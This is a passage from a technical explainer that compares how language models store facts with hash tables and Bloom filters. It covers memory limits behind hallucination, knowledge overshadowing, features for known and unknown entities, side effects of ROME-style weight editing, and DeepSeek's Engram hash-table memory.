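Total memory shrinks only when some facts help to predict others. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, for example, people always work in the city where their employer has its headquarters, so the working city adds nothing to the 47.6 bits per person. If the 263 headquarters were spread over 128 cities, a network could store their locations in about 1,800 bits. A table with a separate entry for each person's working city would take 70 million bits for 10 million people.

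A hash function can't exploit this regularity, because it sends two employees of the same company to unrelated addresses. Bloom filters and retrieval structures also treat every entry as unrelated to the rest, so their size depends on the number of entries even when the entries share a pattern. An engineer could notice the pattern and leave out the cities where employees work, but the data structure doesn't do this automatically. Compressed sensing exploits sparsity, but its standard guarantees cover every combination of a few active items, including combinations that never occur.

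Neural networks can find such regularities during training. On real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorised individual passages while they had room. Predictions of new text began to improve only when the data exceeded the models' capacity. One explanation they mention is that a full model has to share information between passages. In the biographies, a network could give people with the same employer similar vectors and use the same weights to supply the city for all of them. It would then probably give the wrong city for an employee who works away from headquarters. A hash table would have no particular tendency to make this error.

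## Hallucinated facts as false positives

A language model that lacks room for all the facts in its training data often generates confident false statements, called hallucinations, rather than indicating that it doesn't know the facts it lost. Guo and Li (2026) argue in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that limited memory is enough to cause these errors. They treat a language model as a membership test, like a Bloom filter, and count hallucinations as its false positives.

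### The minimum memory per fact

The theory starts with a large collection of plausible claims, such as every combination of a person and a birth date. A few of these claims are facts, picked at random, so knowing some of them doesn't help to work out the others. The training data contains every fact, and every other claim counts as false, so the network only has to store which claims are facts.

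For each claim, the network returns a score between 0 and 1, its confidence that the claim is a fact. Let μ_K be the distribution of scores among the facts and μ_N the distribution among the non-facts. Guo and Li proved that, for a large number of facts that make up a tiny share of all claims,

memory per fact ≥ KL(μ_K‖μ_N) = Σ μ_K(x) · log2(μ_K(x)/μ_N(x))

where the sum runs over the possible scores x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how much one distribution differs from another. Memory here means the information in the weights about which claims are facts. The minimum for a given accuracy is the smallest KL among all pairs of distributions that are accurate enough, and Guo and Li proved that this minimum is achievable.

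Suppose every fact scores 0.99, one non-fact in 1,024 also scores 0.99, and all other non-facts score 0. The sum then has a single term, log2(1/(1/1,024)), which is 10 bits. A random claim would get the high score once in 1,024 times, so making sure that every fact gets it takes at least 10 bits per fact, the same minimum as for a filter with no false negatives.

Even an error rate of one in 1,024 produces many errors when there are many plausible non-facts. With a million facts and a billion non-facts, the network accepts about a million false claims, or about one for every fact. With a trillion non-facts, it accepts about a thousand for every fact.

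### Why the best scheme is confidently wrong

The theorem allows many ways of making errors. A network short of memory might forget some facts, or give middling scores to everything it is unsure about. Guo and Li worked out which way is best under log-loss, the kind of loss that language models are trained on. A fact with score x adds −ln x to the loss, and a non-fact with score x adds −ln(1 − x). If the average loss may be at most ε_K on facts and ε_N on non-facts, exactly one pair of distributions needs the least memory:

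- Every fact gets the score x* = e^(−ε_K).
- A share q* = ε_N/(−ln(1 − x*)) of the non-facts gets the same score x*.
- All other non-facts get 0.

The memory per fact is then log2(1/q*), so memory alone determines q*, the share of non-facts that the network accepts. At 10 bits per fact, q* is 1/1,024 whether the shared score is 0.9 or 0.99. The balance between the two losses changes only the network's confidence.

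Forgetting some facts to recognise others more reliably is a bad use of memory under this loss. Suppose training gives equal weight to the average losses on facts and on non-facts, and the network has 10 bits per fact. The best shared score is 1/(1 + q*), or about 0.999, and the two losses add up to about 0.008. If the network instead used its memory to recognise only half the facts, its false positive rate would fall to about one in four million. But it couldn't distinguish the forgotten facts from ordinary non-facts, so it would have to give them all the same score. A score of 0 would make the loss on the forgotten facts infinite. The best score is 1/3, which gives a total loss of about 0.95, more than 100 times as much as before.

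The score of 0.999 would be accurate in a test with equal numbers of facts and non-facts, where only about one accepted claim in a thousand is false. If non-facts outnumber facts by a million to one, the network accepts nearly a thousand false claims for each true one, and the same score is far too high. The network's confidence therefore reflects the mix of claims in its training, which may be very different from the mix it is later given.

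### Thresholds and two-sided filters

In the optimal scheme, the accepted non-facts have exactly the same score as the facts, so any score threshold that removes one of these errors also removes every fact.

A real network's scores are more spread out, so a higher threshold can exclude some false claims, but only by rejecting some facts as well. Guo and Li analyse any such yes-or-no rule as a two-sided filter, which makes both false negatives and false positives. If it rejects a share f of the facts and accepts a share ε of the non-facts, it needs at least

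(1 − f) · log2((1 − f)/ε) + f · log2(f/(1 − ε))

bits per fact. At 10 bits per fact, the formula gives these error rates:

| Share of facts rejected | Lowest possible false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 10% | 1 in 3,200 |
| 25% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 4.2 million |

Forgetting half of the facts leaves 20 bits for each of the others, which by itself would give a false positive rate of about one in a million. The filter's rate is a quarter of that because the forgotten facts can be whichever ones are hardest to fit in. This trade makes sense if false claims do much more harm than missing answers. But a threshold can't lower both error rates at once in a filter that already uses its memory perfectly.

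Guo and Li also describe a hash-based filter that reaches this limit. In the simplest version, a hash function turns each claim into a list of random numbers, and the filter stores another list. To check a claim, the filter multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the results and divides the total by a prime number. It accepts the claim if the remainder is 0. With the prime 1,021, a random claim has a 1 in 1,021 chance of passing. To build the filter, a program searches for a stored list that lets enough of the facts pass. The search would take far too long in practice, but the construction proves that random hashing can use as little memory as any other method when the facts are random.

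A Bloom filter's size doesn't depend on the number of possible claims, but a filter that does the reverse, missing some facts but never accepting a non-fact, needs more memory as that number grows. As ε approaches 0, the formula goes to infinity unless the filter rejects everything, though the memory needed is finite for a finite collection of claims. An error-free record of n facts among u claims needs at least log2 C(u, n) bits, as Rae, Bartunov and Lillicrap (2019) explain in *Meta-Learning Neural Bloom Filters*. For a million facts among a trillion claims, that is about 21 bits per fact, and every further thousandfold increase in possible claims adds 10 bits. A filter that may miss half of the facts, but must never accept a non-fact, still needs about 10 bits per fact, and 5 more for each thousandfold increase.

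Guo and Li argue that even a model with billions of parameters devotes only a small part of its memory to random facts. Grammar and other regularities help with far more predictions, so the model learns them first, and common training methods also discourage pure memorisation. Guo and Li expect additional training on particular facts to help, because it makes the model devote more memory to them. Looking facts up in an outside source avoids the memory limit altogether.

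### Networks trained to recognise strings

To test the theory, Guo and Li trained small transformers to distinguish 15,145 random strings of 15 letters from all other strings of that length. Each network had two layers and 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters, or roughly 0.6, 1 or 2 per stored string. Each training step used all the stored strings and an equal number of new random ones. An exact record would take about 58 bits per string, so all three networks had far too little memory to avoid errors.

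When the stored strings had scores close together, many other strings scored in the same high range, as the theory predicts. With one parameter per string and equal weight on both kinds of error, the score distributions had a KL of 1.81 bits per string. The best possible scheme would need 1.61 bits for the same losses, so the network was about 12% above the minimum. By the theorem, its weights must contain at least 1.81 bits about each string, which is close to the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. A minimum of 1.61 bits corresponds to a q* of about 33%, so the experiment tested a heavily overloaded memory with a false positive rate of about a third, far above the one error in a thousand in the example.

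Giving errors on stored strings four times as much weight as errors on other strings raised the excess to 20%. It also lowered the KL to 1.58 bits, so the network stored less usable information per string, although in theory the weighting should affect only its confidence. Guo and Li conclude that training should emphasise rejecting non-facts.

They also varied the share of possible claims that were facts. The excess was 12% to 17% when facts made up 3% of the claims, and 40% to 45% when they made up 30%, where the assumption that facts are rare no longer holds. An appendix gives the share in the main experiment as 0.3%, but 15,145 out of all 15-letter strings is about one in 10^17. The similar results at 0.3% and 3% suggest that this discrepancy matters little for the comparison with the bound. All the experiments used a single random seed.

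The second test used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with two billion parameters. Guo and Li left its weights unchanged and trained small additional matrices (LoRA) to record either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs. These matrices had 104,448 or 208,896 parameters. Each false ISBN began with the first four digits of a real one and had a valid check digit, so the model couldn't reject it by its format.

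In 12 runs, the score distributions were 14% to 22% above the theoretical minimum. Pretraining sped up learning but didn't bring the model noticeably closer to that minimum, and real ISBNs were no easier than random numbers. The added matrices stored about 0.27 bits per trainable parameter in the smaller version and 0.17 in the larger. They can make only restricted changes to the model, so the number of parameters greatly overstates how much they can memorise. In one run with ISBNs, the KL divergence between the score distributions was 3.44 bits per fact. With that much memory, even an optimal scheme would accept about one false ISBN in eleven.

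These experiments support the prediction about the shape of the errors, since the networks gave high scores to many non-facts instead of being uniformly uncertain. But the networks were trained to judge claims and regularly saw false examples. A language model learns mostly from text and has to produce an answer, which makes it more like a retrieval structure than a filter.

### Which false claims pass?

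The theorem determines how many non-facts a network accepts, but not which ones. A network could accept a random 1 in 1,024 non-facts, as a hash-based filter would, or the 1 in 1,024 most similar to real facts. When the facts are random, both cases require the same minimum memory. Finding that a network tends to accept non-facts similar to real facts would therefore be evidence against hashing, but would not refute the memory limit. Guo and Li do not report whether the strings their networks wrongly accepted resembled the stored ones.

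A network can store items in less memory when they share a pattern. Rae and colleagues trained a network to record new sets in a memory matrix by adding an outer product for each item, much like the outer-product memory for facts. When the items had no common structure, the network learned a method similar to a variant of the Bloom filter. In a highly structured database task, it needed about 30 times less space than an ordinary Bloom filter. If all members of a set look alike, a network can reject most other items by their appearance, so the items it wrongly accepts will tend to look like members.

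Researchers can look for a membership test among a language model's internal features. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model gave at least two correct answers about it and as unknown if every answer was wrong, and they left out the cases in between. They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active for one group but not the other.

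The middle layers contained features of both kinds that worked for all four types of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" feature responds to "Michael Jordan", *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", while the "unknown" feature responds to the altered names "Michael Joordan", *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine". A memory that recognised names only by their general resemblance to stored ones would probably accept these near misses, so the examples favour precise recognition, which hashing would provide. But a handful of examples can't establish an error rate. Yona and colleagues found the opposite tendency in Qwen2.5-7B, where the neuron for Barack Obama responded to most misspellings of his name.

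Measuring random and similarity-based errors separately would require many invented names at different distances from known ones. If the network stores names by hashing, "Michael Joordan" should activate the "known" feature no more often than an unrelated invented name. If its memory is based on similarity, the rate should rise as the invented name gets closer to a real one, as the error rate did for similar words in Balogh's attention heads.

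Ferrando and colleagues also showed that the features influence whether a model answers. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes declines questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline nearly all of 100 such questions. Editing the model's weights so that their outputs no longer contained that feature's direction made it decline far fewer. Strengthening the "known" feature had a smaller effect, but it made the model invent details about a fictional player called Wilson Brown.

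The features act partly through the attention heads that carry facts to the end of the prompt. These heads pay less attention to unknown names, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names. The interventions were large, about twice the length of the vector they changed, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. These results show that the features can control refusals, but not that they are the main reason for each refusal.

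### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, seems to decline to answer questions by default. A user's question activates features associated with "can't answer", unless features for a familiar name suppress them. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it has no definite record of such a person. For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate a group of "known answer" features, which suppress the refusal. If researchers artificially activate these "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model names a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

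The same features can activate in error. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several "known" features were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them made the model decline to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model said it could not confidently name a paper.

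In Bloom filter terms, this mistake is unusual because Karpathy's name does belong to the set of names stored in the model, so a filter for names would correctly accept it. But the question requires a filter for author-paper pairs, and the model seems to use the familiarity of the name instead. This would save memory, because at the same false positive rate, recording one name takes a tenth of the space needed to record ten facts about that person. It would also make false claims about familiar people more likely to pass than false claims about strangers, whereas hashing the whole claim would make both equally likely to pass.

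The account of Claude 3.5 Haiku is also incomplete. Strengthening the "unknown name" features alone did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. Most interventions had to push features far beyond their normal activity, so other mechanisms probably contribute.

### Popular facts that displace rare ones

Some hallucinations mix two true statements. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, coined the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where one part of a question dominates the rest. They attribute it partly to imbalances in the training data. For example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea may answer "Kim Jong Un", a politician, because "North Korea" has overshadowed "singer".

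Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, measured the effect in models trained on artificial data. They created groups of statements that share most of their words but have different answers. For example, "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". One answer appears in 2 to 100 times as many training examples as the other. The error rate is the share of prompts for the rare answer that produce the popular one, divided by the share of prompts for the popular answer that the model gets right.

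This rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of the popularity ratio, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 added about as many errors as going from 50:1 to 100:1. It rose in the same way as the shared text got longer relative to the words that distinguish the two statements. The researchers also found that popular facts tend to displace rarer ones in Olmo, a language model whose training text is public.

A Bloom filter would not make these errors. Inserting an item again changes nothing because its bits are already 1, so popular items have no advantage. Shared words don't matter either, because hashing scatters similar phrases.

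An outer-product memory is a better match. Suppose the keys for the two phrases overlap by 0.3, and the memory adds "Year" 100 times and "Day" once. A lookup for "Happy Groundhog" then gives "Day" a score of 1 and "Year" a score of 30, so the memory returns the more common answer. Training by gradient descent can correct such errors, but Zhang and colleagues trained their models until the loss stopped improving, and the errors remained.

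Overshadowing also increased with model size, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. A shortage of memory doesn't easily explain this. The training data contained at most 19.6 million tokens, or roughly 310 million bits at 16 bits per token. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 2.8 billion parameters could store more than 5 billion bits. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress and generalise more strongly, so they are more likely to apply a popular pattern where it doesn't belong.

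The researchers' proposed remedy also suggests that the right answers were often still in the weights. It hides parts of the prompt to find which words have too little influence on the model's output, then boosts the answers that depend on those words. This improved results on their own overshadowing test by 27.9% without further training. Changing how the memory is read could not recover facts that the weights had lost completely.

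### Facts that models forget

A Bloom filter recognises every item it has stored, but a language model can fail to recall a fact from its training data. Guo and Li cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2025), who generated 400,000 profiles of invented people. A model with about 253 million parameters correctly answered only about 40% of questions about people who appeared four times in the training data. A model with 7.2 million parameters got almost everything wrong. The models produced fluent, false profiles of the people they had failed to learn about, rather than giving no answer.

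Forgetting and hallucinating are separate errors for a filter, which can reject a true claim without accepting a false one. A model that always names an answer makes both errors together, because when it forgets someone's birth city it names another city. Allowing the model to decline separates the errors again. Guo and Li point to studies in which models that may decline refuse questions they could have answered and still hallucinate, as one would expect of a two-sided filter.

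Neural networks used as filters also produce false negatives. Rae and colleagues, like others before them, put the stored items that their network failed to recognise into a small backup Bloom filter. A lookup checks the network first and then the backup, so the whole system has no false negatives. An ordinary language model has no backup that records the facts it failed to store.

### Learned guessing as a rival explanation

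Kalai and colleagues (2025) explain why a model can hallucinate even when it has enough memory. If a random fact never appeared in the training data, the model cannot have stored it, and if it has to answer, it can only guess. They also proved a lower limit on how often a well-calibrated model, meaning one whose stated probabilities match how often it is right, generates false statements. This limit depends on how often a related classifier mistakes false statements for true ones.

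On this account, training teaches a model to guess and testing rewards guessing. A model predicting the text after "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" should name a sport, because a sport usually follows such words. Claude 3.5 Haiku names pickleball when it simply continues the text. Many tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average.

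The refusal features support this explanation. Ferrando and colleagues found the "known" and "unknown" features in the base version of Gemma, and the same features influenced refusals in the chat version. The base model could already tell many familiar names from unfamiliar ones but had not yet been trained to decline questions about the unfamiliar ones. Hallucinations that disappear when a model learns to use such a signal were not caused by a lack of memory.

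Guo and Li's experiments show that guessing about unseen facts isn't necessary for hallucination either. Their networks saw every fact, and training penalised them for accepting any other claim, but they still accepted many false ones. Limited memory and guessing are compatible explanations, since a memory limit can cause classification errors, which Kalai and colleagues show lead to errors in generated text. How much each contributes to the errors of ordinary models remains an open question.

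To test whether false answers come mainly from limited memory or from a habit of guessing, researchers could train models of several sizes on the same invented biographies, teach them all in the same way to decline questions about people outside the set, and ask about new invented people. If the models are close to the memory limit and wrongly decline questions about the same share of known people, each additional bit of memory per fact should halve the rate of false answers. If the false answers come mainly from guessing, the rate should depend much less on model size.

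A second experiment would keep the model's size and facts fixed and penalise wrong answers more heavily. A model that already used its memory as well as possible could give fewer false answers only by declining more questions about known people. If the tested model gave fewer false answers and still answered as many questions about known people correctly, its earlier errors would have come from the incentives or from poor use of its memory. Comparing different kinds of false answers would help to identify overshadowing. If a model kept giving an invented person the employer of a famous person with a similar name, even with plenty of unused memory, neither random hash collisions nor a mere willingness to guess would explain why it chose that employer.

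## Side effects of editing one fact

Researchers can also study how facts share weights by rewriting a single association in a trained model's weights and then testing the model on other subjects. If each fact had its own weights, the model's answers about those subjects would stay the same.

### A rank-one edit

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method that most later work builds on. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact by adding noise to the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely, and then restoring one internal vector at a time. Restoring a middle-layer vector at the last token of the name brought back much of the lost probability, mainly through the MLP layers.

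ROME therefore edits W, the second matrix of one middle MLP layer. It treats W as an outer-product memory whose keys are the neuron activations at the subject's last token. An edit takes three steps:

1. Find the key k\*. ROME runs the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averages the neuron activations at its last token.
2. Find the value v\*. ROME searches for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing what it predicts after "[subject] is a".
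3. Add a matrix Δ to W so that k\* now produces v\*.

Many matrices would do for the third step. They only have to satisfy Δk\* = r, where r = v\* − Wk\* is the change the edit needs. ROME picks the one that disturbs other keys least, measured by the sum of |Δk_i|² over a large sample of keys from Wikipedia text. The minimum satisfies ΔC = λk\*^T, where C = Σ k_i k_i^T is the (uncentred) covariance of the keys and λ is a vector still to be found. Multiplying by C⁻¹ and requiring Δk\* = r gives

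Δ = r · k\*^T C⁻¹ / (k\*^T C⁻¹ k\*)

### How far an edit spreads

The same edit changes the output for any other key k_j by Δk_j = p·r, where

p = k\*^T C⁻¹ k_j / (k\*^T C⁻¹ k\*)

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derive this coefficient, p, in *Knowledge in Superposition* and use it to measure how much two facts overlap. When one fact is edited, the other receives the whole change if p is 1 and none of it if p is 0.

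Suppose a layer has two neurons and the sample contains four keys equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1). C then has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Player A has the key (1, 0), player B has (0, 1), and the player to be edited has (1, 1). For A, the numerator is 1/4 and the denominator is 1/4 + 1, so p is 0.2. For B, p is 0.8.

Now suppose "basketball" leads "baseball" by 1 for both A and B. The edited player's key is the sum of theirs, so his lead is 2. An edit that makes him a baseball player lowers his lead from 2 to −2, a drop of 4. A's lead falls by 0.8 to 0.2, so A still plays basketball. B's falls by 3.2 to −2.2, so B now plays baseball as well. Without C in the formula, p would be 0.5 for both, and both would switch. Including C makes ROME's edit smaller along the direction that many keys use and larger along the one that few use.

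In a large layer, the overlaps are smaller but more numerous. If C covers n stored keys and the layer has m neurons, k_i^T C⁻¹ k_i averages m/n over those keys. For one edit, the values of p² add up to 1/(k_i^T C⁻¹ k_i), where k_i is the edited key, so the sum is typically about n/m. With a million facts and 10,000 neurons, that is 100. The edited fact contributes 1 and the other 99 is spread over the remaining facts, so a typical p is about 0.01, positive or negative.

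A single edit of this kind would do little harm. But after 10,000 edits of similar size, random shifts of 0.01 would add up to about 1, as much as a deliberate edit. If all the shifts were in the same direction, they would reach that total after 100 edits.

### Changing a hash table or a Bloom filter

In a hash table, p can only be 0 or 1, because two keys either share a slot and change together, or have separate slots, in which case the program can overwrite one without changing the other.

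A retrieval structure behaves more like the matrix because its keys share cells. In the earlier example with three keys and four cells, key B's value is the sum of cells 2 and 3. Flipping cell 2 changes B's value but also changes the value of key A, which uses cells 1 and 2. Flipping cell 1 as well restores A's value. So it is possible to change only B, but finding the right edit requires knowing the other keys.

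A Bloom filter has no values to change, but a program could try to delete an item by resetting its bits to 0. Every other item that uses one of those bits then becomes a false negative. In the filter with 10,000 bits, 7 hash functions and 1,000 items, deleting one item has a 0.07% chance of clearing any given bit of another item. Each item uses seven bits, so its risk is about 0.5%, and one deletion loses about five other items. Deleting 100 items clears nearly 7% of the array and loses about 39% of the remaining 900.

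Deleting one item from a standard Bloom filter can completely remove others, whether or not they are similar to it. Editing one fact in a weight matrix instead shifts other facts by varying amounts, with the largest shifts in facts whose keys overlap most with the edited one. A counting Bloom filter allows safe deletion because it stores how many items use each cell, so a program can subtract one item's contribution. A plain sum of outer products would allow the same subtraction, but a trained matrix does not store what each fact contributed.

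### Overlaps in eleven models

Hu and colleagues calculated p for every pair among 128 facts, in every layer of 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. In all of them, the overlaps had a sharp peak at zero and a long tail of much larger values. The angles between keys clustered around 90 degrees after the correction by C, but not before it.

The largest overlaps between pairs in the first layer were close to 1. The table gives p for some of these pairs. These values are not symmetric, because the formula for p divides by a quantity that depends on the edited key.

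| Fact edited | Other fact | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky | Vladimir Bukovsky | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Patrick Rambaud | Pierre Trabaud | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Mac OS X 10.1 | Windows 8.1 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Windows 8.1 | Mac OS X 10.1 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Windows 2000 | Windows Server 2012 | 0.71 | 0.35 or less | 0.07 or less |

In GPT-J, seven pairs had an overlap of 1.00, and the next highest value was 0.13. Hu and colleagues attribute the high values to how closely the facts are related. For example, Mayakovsky and Bukovsky were both native speakers of Russian. By their formula, an edit in this layer that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's to French.

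A simpler explanation is that the names in each pair end in the same token, and the experiment reads the key at that token. All seven pairs end in the same letters, such as "ovsky" or the "1" of "8.1" and "10.1". GPT-J runs its attention and MLP layers in parallel, so its first MLP layer receives no information from a name's earlier tokens. Two names with the same last token would have identical keys in that layer, even if the facts about them differ. This is an inference, but it would also explain why an Apple product and a Microsoft product overlap completely.

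These first-layer values are therefore weak evidence about edits in the middle layers, where attention has already brought in the rest of the name. Hu and colleagues also found overlaps in those layers, and they report more overlap in later layers and in smaller models. They compare layers and models by kurtosis, which describes how peaked and long-tailed a distribution is. Kurtosis would stay the same if every overlap were ten times as large, so it measures interference between facts only indirectly.

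### Many edits in a row

The formula predicts that later edits will damage earlier ones, and that the first edits will be damaged most because more edits follow them. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the first and last quarters of a series of edits. With three methods that change the model's own weights, edits in the last quarter worked considerably better than those in the first.

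Repeated editing can damage unrelated facts sooner than the edited ones. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the score for leaving unrelated examples unchanged fell from 100% after one ROME edit to about 67% after ten, and was about 73% after 100. The edited facts were still about 99% correct.

Over thousands of edits, the damage spreads to the model's general abilities. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Llama 3 was edited with MEMIT. This successor to ROME inserts many facts at once and spreads each over several layers. Performance was stable at first, declined rapidly after 1,000 edits and had almost entirely collapsed by 2,000.

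The usual tests can miss such a collapse. Anand (2026) reports in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* that three of five combinations of model and method fell to chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, after 1,000 edits. Every edit still counted as successful, and the test of unrelated answers showed no damage.

### Writing in unused directions

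If damage comes from overlap, an editor could avoid it by writing only in directions that other keys don't use. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and finds the directions in which those keys have almost no component, using a cutoff of 0.01 on the eigenvalues of their covariance. It then keeps only the part of each edit that lies in those directions. In the two-neuron example, if no stored fact used the second direction, the edit could be confined to that direction and A's lead would not change.

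The edit can act only through the edited key's component in the unused directions, so that component can't be zero. If that component is 1% of the key's length, the weights must change 100 times as much as they would if the edit could use the whole key. A change that large can noticeably alter the output for other facts whose keys have even a small component in those directions.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 98.9% of AlphaEdit's edits, compared with 64.4% of ROME's. But AlphaEdit's score for related subjects that should have kept their answers fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, even though its proof guarantees that protected facts don't change. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that the covariance of real keys usually has no zero eigenvalues, so no direction is completely unused. Each edit therefore slightly affects the protected facts,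 and the paper measured an effect that grew with the number of edits.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced AlphaEdit's main results and then continued to 10,000 edits. A model with no information about the facts would score about 50% on either measure.

| Edits | Llama 3 8B: edits in effect | Llama 3 8B: related facts kept | GPT-J: edits in effect | GPT-J: related facts kept |
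|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 51.4% |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 52.9% | 97.8% | 62.2% |

If the edits had used up the free directions, that would explain the drop at 5,000 edits but not the recovery in GPT-J. Suresh and Hariharan can't say whether that recovery is real. They also found that the edited models wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, possibly because of a fault in the published code.

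### Can training remove collisions?

Earlier weights compute the keys that reach W, so an editor that changes only W can't change their overlaps, which are as fixed as the addresses in a hash table. It can still choose which part of a key its edit acts on, and AlphaEdit's success over the first few thousand edits shows that this choice matters. Unlike two keys with the same hash address, two keys with an overlap of 0.95 still differ, and a matrix can use the difference to give them separate values.

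Ordinary training can also change the keys. If GPT-J's first layer can't distinguish Mayakovsky from Bukovsky, later layers still can once attention has combined the parts of each name. A hash function that maps both names to the same value will keep doing so unless a programmer replaces the function.

Damage doesn't have to grow with every edit. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) studied the technique of lifelong normalization in sequences of 20,000 edits to Llama 3. The last 10,000 edits worked better when they followed the first 10,000 than when editing began with them. If every edit simply used up room in the weights, the early edits should have made the later ones harder.

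### Is the editing method to blame?

The damage in these results may come from a crude editing method, which would make edits a poor way to measure how the model stored its facts.

Side effects depend largely on the editing method. Meng and colleagues made the same edits, one at a time, with ROME and by fine-tuning a single layer. Both methods started from the same GPT-J model, so the stored facts were the same. They checked related subjects for whom the old answer was still correct. The model gave the old answer a higher probability than the new one in 83.0% of these cases before editing, 78.9% after ROME and only 10.3% after fine-tuning.

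Long sequences of edits cause further problems. Zhang and colleagues measured the norm, or overall size, of one matrix in GPT-J during 10,000 MEMIT edits, and it rose from 106 to 20,947. When they removed the parts of each edit that interfered with the strongest directions of the original matrix, the norm reached only 163, and the share of edits in effect rose from 54% to 98%. A lack of room in the weights therefore can't explain why only 54% of the edits were in effect before.

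Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* that a matrix with a large norm gives its layer too much influence over the model's output. They report that limiting the norm's growth and overfitting allowed 10,000 edits without any loss on other tasks. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) found that successive edits to a model for images and text increasingly changed the same small set of weights, mostly in the same direction, so the editing procedure itself was creating overlap.

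An edit may also leave the original fact in place. ROME searches for a value strong enough to produce the new answer, but other layers may still supply the old one. In that case, the experiment measures how the edit affects other facts, which may not show how training stored the original fact.

But a better method could not remove every side effect. In the two-neuron example, the edited player's key is the sum of A's and B's keys, so A's and B's leads must add up to his new lead of −2. At least one of them has to switch to baseball, whatever change an editor makes to W. In any layer with more stored keys than neurons, some keys are combinations of others, and changing the output for one of these must change the output for at least one other key. ROME's formula gives the smallest total squared change that a single edit to this matrix can cause over the sampled keys. A different method can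 only spread the change differently, for example by changing the outputs for many facts too little to alter their answers.

An editing method can avoid this constraint by storing new facts outside the shared matrix. *EngramEdit* (2026) puts them in a separate memory attached to the model. Over 5,000 edits, the model could recall the new facts when prompted in different wordings, and it largely kept its unrelated knowledge.

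## A language model with a real hash table

*EngramEdit* works on language models that contain a real hash table. The design, called Engram, was introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* by Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Programmers choose Engram's hash functions, and training fills in the table. Engram is a useful control for the analogy because researchers can compare ordinary weights with a memory that certainly uses hashing. *Compressing Neural Networks with the Hashing Trick* (2015) had already used hashing inside neural networks to save memory, by making random groups of connections share one weight.

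At least two released models have such tables. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) released in September, the tables take up 203 GB, or 40% of the model's files. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 51 billion parameters in its tables and 125 billion elsewhere.

### From tokens to rows

Engram adds a lookup to a few of the model's layers. At each token it does the following:

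1. It replaces tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space with a single token number.
2. It takes the short sequences that end at the current token. At "Jordan", these might be "Michael Jordan" and "is Michael Jordan".
3. It puts each sequence through eight hash functions. Each function has its own table and picks one row, which is a learned vector.
4. It joins all the rows end to end into one vector, e.
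5. It multiplies e by two learned matrices to get a key k and a value v.
6. It multiplies v by a gate α between 0 and 1 and adds the result to the residual stream. The original design also mixes in values from nearby positions.

*Paper Summary #17* (2026) gives the hash function explicitly. The function multiplies each token's number by a constant that depends on the token's position, combines the products with XOR (which compares two binary numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 where they differ), and takes the remainder after dividing by the table size. Suppose "Michael" is token 5, "Jordan" is token 9, the constants are 7 for the earlier token and 3 for the later one, and the table has 11 rows. "Michael Jordan" gives 35 XOR 27, which is 56, so its row is 1. "Jordan Michael" gives 63 XOR 15, which is 48, so its row is 4.

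The addresses depend only on the tokens, but the gate also depends on the context. It compares k with h, the vector that the model has computed for the current position:

α = σ(RMSNorm(h) · RMSNorm(k) / √d)

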